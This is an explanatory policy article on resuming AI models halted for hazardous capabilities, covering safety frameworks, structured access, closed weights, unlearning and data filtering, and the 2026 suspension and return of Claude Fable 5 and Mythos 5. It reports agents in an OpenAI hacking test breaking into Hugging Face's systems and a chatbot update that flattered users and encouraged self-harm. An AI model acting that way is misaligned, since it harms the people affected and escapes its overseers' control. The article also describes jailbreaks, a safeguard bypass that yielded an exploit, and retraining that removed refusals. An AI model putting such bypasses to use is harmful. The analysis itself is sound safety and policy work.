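# Access controls on AI models resumed with hazardous capabilities restricted

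## What it means to resume an AI model with its hazards restricted

Most people use general-purpose AI models, where a single model can draft letters, repair software and explain chemistry. The strongest can also find exploitable flaws in software or help design a pathogen. If a developer or a government stops work on a model because of those dangerous abilities, one way to resume is to bring the model back for ordinary purposes and withhold them. A model resumed this way is a *hazard-restricted model*. Whether its return is safe depends largely on four *access controls*: the developer keeps the model on computers it controls, limits the model to certain fields of work, checks who the customers are, and monitors what they do.

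### Halts and the thresholds behind them

A *halt* is a stop to the development or deployment of AI models, ordered or voluntary, that lasts until stated conditions are met. *Resumption* is the restart of development or deployment after a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced systems that would last until researchers have justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades. Actual halts have been far smaller. US export controls kept models from the developer Anthropic offline for about two weeks in June 2026, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

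The safety rules of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, define a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if, with no human guiding it, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only the goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It was therefore pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had another reason to slow down, because agents in one of its hacking tests had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*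 (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer.

Engineers reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume under the new isolation and monitoring rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the large run to 28 August and describes a plan to release the model widely but at first give only a small group of testers its advanced hacking abilities. The restricted release followed on 3 September, about four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. The episode is good evidence that a company can carry out a conditional resumption, but weak evidence that the conditions were the right ones, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged when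 Astra had crossed it and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

Tying safeguards to capability thresholds dates to September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy defined levels of capability, paired each with required safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready when a model reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. A pause that ends once the safeguards are in place is already a conditional resumption. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold once it had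 implemented the required safeguards and run a follow-up assessment. Access controls were part of the plan by October 2024, when Anthropic listed them as the first of four layers of protection, with looser safeguards for vetted partners.

Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026 by dropping its promise to pause. It argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Williams and Freund report that crossing a threshold had also become so burdensome that the company had an incentive not to declare it. They also point out that the promise had always contained an escape clause. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, still ties safeguards to thresholds. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological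 weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining automated filters, access controls for trusted users and protections against theft. The company may still choose to pause, but it has not committed to doing so.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter as written. It prohibits deploying a model at the "High" level until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the "Critical" level it applies the same standard during development too. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite of the framework was under way.

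AI developers' safety frameworks are often vague about when a halt may end. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's halting policy a score of 25%, partly because the policy promised to halt development until the danger was "mitigated or contained" without defining either word. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) sketch a tighter rule that states might adopt, which would require a developer to fix any unmanageable risk found in tests, and pass further tests, before large-scale deployment.

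Some proposals would trigger a halt when the computation used in training exceeds a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors this approach because regulators can measure computation in advance, while tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. But a computation limit is an awkward starting point for a partial resumption because it identifies a model as large without identifying which ability to withhold.

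### Why not simply keep the model off

The most obvious reason to resume a general model with restrictions, rather than halt it fully, is that most of its uses are harmless. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. They covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. Although Anthropic had deliberately made them overcautious, they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates that if a developer required verification for every question about pathogens, however innocent, only 0.85% of queries would be affected. A full halt also blocks all the other queries. For example, the payments company Stripe, an early Fable customer, reported that the model had finished in a day a change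 across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months.

These percentages count requests, which are a poor measure of harm or benefit because a single successful session could matter more than a million ordinary ones. The restrictions also affect some users more than others. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, so medical researchers lost far more than the average user.

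Self-imposed halts are also expensive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A halt may also be too short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this problem. If the hazard is *w* when a pause begins, and safety research reduces it at a rate *m*, then after a time *v* the hazard is *w*e^(−*mv*). A useful pause has to start before the hazard passes an agreed ceiling, last long enough that development stays under the ceiling when it restarts, and finish before the pausing side loses its lead. In one worked example, the pause needs to last 35.5 months, but the lead allows only 12. Other assumptions would give other numbers, but a halt that ends too early leaves some of the hazard in place, and something else then has to contain it.

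### What restriction does to a model

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* that weights are both a file and a tool. People can copy them like any other file and, with the right computer, use them to finish an essay.

*Open weights* are weights that anyone can download. Microsoft researchers published their chatbot DialoGPT this way. They worried about offensive output, so they left out the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. *Closed weights* stay with the developer, who lets customers use the model through an interface. OpenAI did this with its GPT-3 models, which approved users could query but not download.

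A developer can restrict a dangerous ability in two broad ways. With *removal*, the ability is absent from the weights, either because the model never learned it or because someone erased it. For instance, a developer could keep a language model from learning to diagnose illness by taking medical texts out of its training data. With *suppression*, the ability stays in the weights, but the model or the service around it keeps users from getting access to that ability. Claude Fable 5 is an example of suppression. Anthropic launched it together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for selected users. When Fable's classifiers catch a request for hacking help, the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, while a cleared user of Mythos gets the full answer.

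People can get around suppression with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example by inventing a professional role and a legitimate purpose for a request the model would otherwise refuse. A *universal jailbreak* unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once. Outside testers found no universal jailbreaks for Fable in more than 1,000 hours of a bounty programme, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them completely.

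*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, so it doesn't require access to that model's weights. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to collect Claude's answers to train competing models, which could then be released without Claude's safeguards.

### Structured access

Managing these risks by controlling the connection between user and model is called *structured access*, a term from Shevlane's 2022 chapter. Debate at the time centred on what AI researchers should publish. Shevlane, then at Oxford, thought that choosing what to publish was a poor way to control a technology with both good and bad uses, because anyone who knows enough to run the system can use it for any purpose. Published information is also easy to pass on and impossible to take back.

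The alternative was to let people use a model without giving them its files. Laboratories that make DNA to order already do something similar by screening each order first. For AI, Shevlane distinguished *use controls*, which govern who may use a system and for what, from *modification and reproduction controls*, which stop users from altering the system or building their own version to escape the use controls. Developers can build use controls into the software or the procedures around it. For example, a developer worried about medical diagnosis could refuse customers who want the model for that purpose, without changing the training data. These controls are much easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor usage, cut off users who break the rules, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

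Wybitul illustrates why the customer's identity matters. A vaccine researcher might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might someone trying to get a virus past the immune system. The wording is the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish between them, and it will turn away some researchers and help some attackers.

One objection to structured access is that it gives the companies that run it a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release lets people use a system but gives them no say over how others use it. Both points seem right, but the reply depends on institutions that hardly existed in 2022.

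Developers and researchers have since proposed specific controls. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends vetting customers much as banks do and restricting fine-tuning (further training by the user). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes open weights for small teaching models, and identity checks and usage monitoring for more capable ones.

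### The argument for resuming

Put together, these ideas yield an argument that policy may allow a halted model to return:

1. The hazardous capability is suppressed rather than absent, or someone can restore it cheaply.
2. Whoever holds the weights can restore it, so the weights must stay closed.
3. A developer can hold a closed model to permitted domains, customers and uses.
4. These controls will hold against leaks, copying and substitutes for as long as society needs to prepare.
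5. So policy may permit resumption.

Steps 1 and 2 are the reasons access controls are needed, and steps 3 and 4 are the claim that those controls are enough. If steps 1 and 2 are wrong because developers can reliably delete a dangerous ability, they could publish the weights and skip most of the controls, which would make resumption easier. If steps 3 and 4 are wrong because people can get past the controls or the controls come too late, resumption on these terms is unsafe.

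Step 1 would be false if developers could reliably remove a hazardous ability from a model. Removal would count as reliable if the model stayed useful for other work and a skilled team with its weights and a decent budget could not retrain it to recover the ability for much less than the cost of building that ability from scratch. Wybitul notes that many methods of erasing knowledge only mask it. Training separate models that never learn the hazardous material would be more robust, but a developer might have to maintain dozens of them.

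Step 2 would be wrong if determined attackers could not break a lock on published weights. Shevlane lists some possible locks, including weights that work only with a secret key and models designed to stop working if retrained, but says it is hard to control software on a user's own machine. The step would also matter little if restoring the ability took more resources than reaching the same harmful result by other means.

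Step 3 can fail if attackers obtain genuine credentials or split a forbidden task into questions that each look innocent. It can also fail if the controls stop attackers but block so much legitimate activity that little has resumed in practice.

Step 4 depends on how long society needs to prepare and how long the restriction lasts, both of which are hard to estimate. In the case of hacking, software owners need time to repair flaws in their software before attackers get an equally capable tool. A *leak*, meaning the loss of the weights or of the credentials that open a restricted model, could end the restriction suddenly, and distillation could gradually weaken it. Even perfect controls on one model are useless once a rival publishes an equally capable one. The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag is shorter than the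 preparation takes, step 4 is false. The step is also too vague to test until "as long as society needs" is replaced by a list of preparations with dates.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because the model itself can also be a source of danger. OpenAI distinguishes between harm caused by malicious users and harm caused by a model's own unauthorised actions, and it notes that the second kind can happen during development as well as after release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI believes that the safeguards then running on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but controls on customers do not protect against a model that has not yet been released to them.

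## Why restriction may require keeping the weights closed

The argument for resuming starts from the claims that the dangerous ability is still in the weights or easy to put back (premise 1), and that whoever holds the weights can put it back (premise 2). How far these claims hold depends on how the developer restricted the model. A developer can filter the training text, train the model afterwards to forget a subject, train it to refuse certain requests, or place classifiers between the model and its users. *Position* (2026) sorts such measures into controls on the data, on the learning and on the system around the model. As a rough rule, the later in this process a developer adds a restriction, the less work it takes to undo.

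Because filtering has to happen before training, a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to train a replacement from scratch. Halts of two to four weeks, like those of 2026, leave little time for that, so a model that returns quickly almost certainly has the ability suppressed.

### What a holder of the weights can undo

Classifiers are the easiest safeguard to remove because they are separate programs, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this step trivial. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that publishing classifiers alongside the weights still prevents accidents and deters unskilled attackers. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI produced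 the framework with Z.AI, a company that publishes its models' weights, so it is unlikely to have been written to argue against openness.

Refusal training changes the weights themselves so that the model declines certain requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added well-known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked for working attacks on known software flaws but stated no bad intent. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be, because its testers used only prompts, while people who host the model themselves can also remove the refusals.

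Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had its staff test how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a model like it. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate was close to 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and specialist datasets, and another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

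The biology version improved a lot. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the human expert baseline. The retrained model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's service, on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. The two scored about the same on four outside tests run with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The hacking version barely improved, and no version could break into the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was below that level too, and the company published the weights.

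This is decent evidence that releasing gpt-oss was reasonable, but also evidence against relying on suppression, because the training removed the model's refusals completely. The release was tolerable because the underlying model was not very dangerous by OpenAI's standards and other open models were already nearly as good at biology. Neither would be true of a model halted because its abilities crossed a threshold. The study may also understate what attackers could do, since its training sets were small and its tools were simple. Wallace and colleagues add that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, could still bring open models to the High level or beyond.

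*Unlearning* is further training meant to erase knowledge that a model already has. If it worked reliably, it would be ideal for resumption, because a developer could apply it to a halted model and then publish the result. So far, unlearning mostly hides knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an early method that lost most of its effect after retraining on as few as ten examples unrelated to the erased subject. Inventors of newer methods often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps of retraining, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge.

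*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), a September paper on unlearning, attributes earlier failures to models learning to suppress the target knowledge instead of losing it. Its method limits which parts of the network may change during unlearning, and it beats earlier methods in the paper's own tests. Given the record of such tests, a developer should probably not rely on the method until hostile outsiders have tried to break it. Researchers also have no agreed way to run these comparisons. *TamperBench* (2026), which put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, was a response to researchers each choosing their own attacks and measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists durable removal of dangerous knowledge from open models as an unsolved problem.

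A safeguard on published weights has to defeat the most skilled person willing to share an altered copy, not just a typical criminal. One capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, as Tse and colleagues note, and anybody can then download the altered version. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have already modified specifically to disable safeguards, and report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

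### Leaving the knowledge out

The best evidence against premise 1 comes from filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A list of technical terms flagged suspect documents, and in one version of the pipeline a small classifier then reviewed some of these and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version, without the classifier, removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

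The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. On questions about hazardous biology, in a format that made it hard to guess from the answer choices, they scored at about chance. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, or roughly 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia text did not give them the hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful material.

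Filtering can be more precise than this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 30 times less. The effect of token filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, although these models are tiny by current standards.

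A study from October 2026 is less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights, then retrained them on the missing proteins. Filtering again had a greater effect on the larger models, which also needed more computation to recover. But even the largest regained its lost performance for $47 to $79 worth of computing, and it became only slightly worse at handling other proteins. The original training took about 5,700 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations), by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The retraining took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, less than half of one percent of that.

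Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could also undo the *Deep Ignorance* filtering for under $100. Judged on computing costs alone, that is far too cheap for the filtering to count as reliable removal.

How hard it is to restore a filtered ability depends partly on how hard the data is to get. The viral proteins were in a public database. Hazardous laboratory knowledge is harder to collect, and O'Brien and colleagues think this could become the real bottleneck. The relatively harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to create, and they guess that a good substitute might take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. Filtering seems to make data the main obstacle instead of computing. That would stop many amateurs but probably not a government laboratory, which has less need of the model anyway. Nobody has measured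 how the quality of such a dataset affects the ability it restores, so the size of this barrier is mostly a guess.

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summaries. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together. Someone who needs a single fact and has found the right paper can read it without a model's help, but a model would be more useful for a project that draws on hundreds of papers. Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search engine can match a model that has the knowledge on hard practical tasks. Human experts search their own field better than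 novices do, so the model without the knowledge seems likely to do somewhat worse.

A company that keeps its weights closed could make use of this weakness by serving everyone the same model, which lacks the hazardous knowledge, and connecting it to a restricted library only for customers it trusts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build something similar into the model. During training, the method steers hazardous knowledge into separate modules, which the developer can later switch on for some users and off for others. In principle, a developer could also publish the model without those modules. Anthropic, which contributed to the work, has not tried the method at the scale of its leading models, and has measured only how well the modified models predict text. In an online discussion of the method, one commenter worried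 that a sufficiently capable model might infer the missing knowledge. Someone replied that having to work through millions of tokens of virology first would at least make misuse more expensive.

### Pathogens and software flaws

A serious objection to keeping weights closed is that removing hazardous capabilities might go deep enough to make open weights safe. The objection is strongest in biology, where much of what makes a model dangerous is specific knowledge found in a small share of documents. Filtering appears to suit this kind of knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can pick up toxicity or a willingness to help with crimes from almost anywhere, but not the details of virology.

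Even so, partial filtering may achieve nothing. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without the cut. Filtering enough to make a difference would also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers want. A developer might accept that loss for a general model and sell the full version to laboratories, but the full version would again need access controls. For biology, then, premise 1 is true of today's models but might not stay true. If the missing data were hard to assemble, a model that never learned biology could be a reasonable candidate for open weights.

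Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out what it does, and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended. It needs the same skill to repair software. Casper and colleagues list whether data filtering can separate attack from defence as an open question, and Anthropic concedes that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

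In the gpt-oss study, the hacking version usually failed because of general weaknesses: it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, or gave up on promising ideas too early. Training that fixes those habits would make the model better at both programming and hacking. Z.AI seems to have seen something like this in its next model, GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues cite the announcement, which is titled "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". A developer could filter out published attack techniques, but a strong programming model could plausibly reconstruct many of them from the code in front of it. Thinking Machines, another company that releases open weights, is researching whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. For now, premise 1 looks secure for hacking, the ability that led to OpenAI's halt in August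 2026.

### Irreversible release and the cost of closure

When a developer finds a fault in a closed model, it can withdraw the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made one of its chatbots excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss models. Casper and colleagues record more than 3 million downloads a month for the larger version. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or take the model back. For a model with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

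Publishing a dangerous model is a harder mistake to correct than withholding a safe one, because a developer can release weights later but cannot recall them. Since tampering tests still give only a lower bound on what attackers can do, this difference is a strong reason to keep the weights closed at first. It is a weaker reason to keep them closed indefinitely, especially as AISI estimates that the best open models are only four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking ability.

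Keeping the weights closed also has disadvantages. A hospital or ministry that holds the weights can run a model on its own machines, without sending data to anyone. It can adapt the model to its own work or to a language that large companies neglect, and no supplier can change or retire the model. Customers of the two Anthropic models that went offline in June 2026 had no such protection. Open models can also be far cheaper. At list prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

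Closing the weights would also limit research. Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims much more thoroughly when they can examine the weights, and some work on how models reason is impossible without them. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how leaving out part of the training data changes a model's inner workings. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let security teams build defences without depending on a few suppliers, and that they spread control over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries.

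These are good reasons not to close every model. They count for less against closing one that someone has just halted for being dangerous, because weaker open models still provide most of the benefits. But a defender who needs the strongest model on a private network, or a researcher studying deception in the strongest models, would need the developer's permission.

### Licensed weights on secured hardware

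Several proposals fall between keeping the weights on a company's own servers and releasing them to the public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing weights in tiers, and the think tank CFG suggests that some weights might one day be available only to verified users for approved purposes. A contract alone would give little protection, since a licensed customer could still copy or retrain the model. In a more ambitious version, the developer would also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt and run them. Customers could then use the model in their own buildings but could not read or alter it.

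Tse and colleagues describe such methods as promising but undemonstrated on the largest models. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking might help in niche cases, but worry that the special equipment would shut out poorer users. They are even more doubtful about *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss has around 120 billion. A developer could also release most of the model and keep a few layers on its own servers. However, attackers can easily reconstruct small missing pieces, and researchers do not yet know how much a developer would have to hold back, or how much the constant traffic between the two parts would slow the model.

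If the locks did work, they would give customers back their privacy and some independence from the supplier. Premise 2 would still hold, because the customer would have the file without controlling the weights. Access would still be closed, even with the model stored on the customer's premises, and one successful extraction would have the same effect as a public release.

Developers today can release a model in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time with the model, and Z.AI could stop or reverse the release until it published the weights.

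## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had never published the weights of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so it could withdraw both models within hours when the US government intervened on 12 June 2026. Both were available again within three weeks. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) describes the intervention as the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

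### From release to shutdown

In April, Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to 12 American companies so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. The programme, called Project Glasswing, grew quickly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, but officials trusted Anthropic less afterwards. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, after learning that a foreign organisation linked to the Chinese Communist Party had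 access to Mythos.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon tested Fable and found prompts that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned them during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient,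 according to Digital Today.

Accounts of the next day differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

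### The nationality problem

The order required Anthropic to get a government licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign national" here excludes US citizens and lawful residents. The term still covered some Anthropic employees. Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models.

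Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to build one. Anthropic already blocked users in China, but a rule based on location is easier to apply than one based on citizenship. A visiting Brazilian student in Boston and an American classmate might use the same network and pay with cards from the same bank. A government that wants to halt a model only for certain people needs the developer to have verified its customers beforehand. Otherwise the halt applies to everyone, including the harmless users a partial halt should spare.

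The government may have wanted a full halt anyway. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that officials used export controls as a legal tool but meant to block everyone, including Americans. Sacks's account fits this reading, since he describes a request to fix or withdraw the product and doesn't mention one to screen out foreigners. Lawyers dispute whether export law reaches this far.

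Some users of the older Mythos Preview kept their access, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. The US order therefore cut off a public body responsible for defence in allied countries. Politicians in France and Britain responded by calling for AI that the US government could not switch off. If their governments act on this, more strong models will be outside American access controls.

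### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. The Kimi result matters most because no order to Anthropic could take that ability away from people who had already downloaded Kimi's weights.

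Anthropic had a stake in these results, but outside experts broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

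The government's case rested more on the model than on the vulnerabilities. In his letter to Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed Mythos's level. Sacks went further and said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

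Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sided with the administration and found it "very concerning" how far the models could get into government and banking systems, according to the law firm Steptoe.

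A sensible version of the government's argument is that any gap in the safeguards is more worrying when the model is more capable. Amazon's prompts produced only minor findings, but someone else using the same approach might have produced worse ones. Anthropic's comparison does not rule this out, because Anthropic tested only what Amazon had already obtained. Its better evidence is that thousands of hours of testing before launch, some of it by the US government and AISI, found no universal jailbreak. Even that is not conclusive, since a patient attacker might succeed with several narrow jailbreaks.

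Based on the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this bypass. It is harder to judge whether officials had good reason to fear a more serious one, because they have not published the evaluation Kessler described. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still considered the severity contested two weeks after the order.

### The return and its terms

Officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, according to press accounts of the negotiations. Security researchers know of no way to build these, so no developer could have met that condition. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the order and who would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department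 had tested open-weight models against the same standard.

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic provide it to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The public still could not use Fable, although it had stronger safeguards. This order makes sense if officials were basing access on who the users were, since they could review a list of 100 organisations but not the general public. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June after what he called an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

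Anthropic announced these changes and commitments:

- A new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Fable tells the user when this happens.
- The classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic says it will try to reduce.
- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff assigned to help them.
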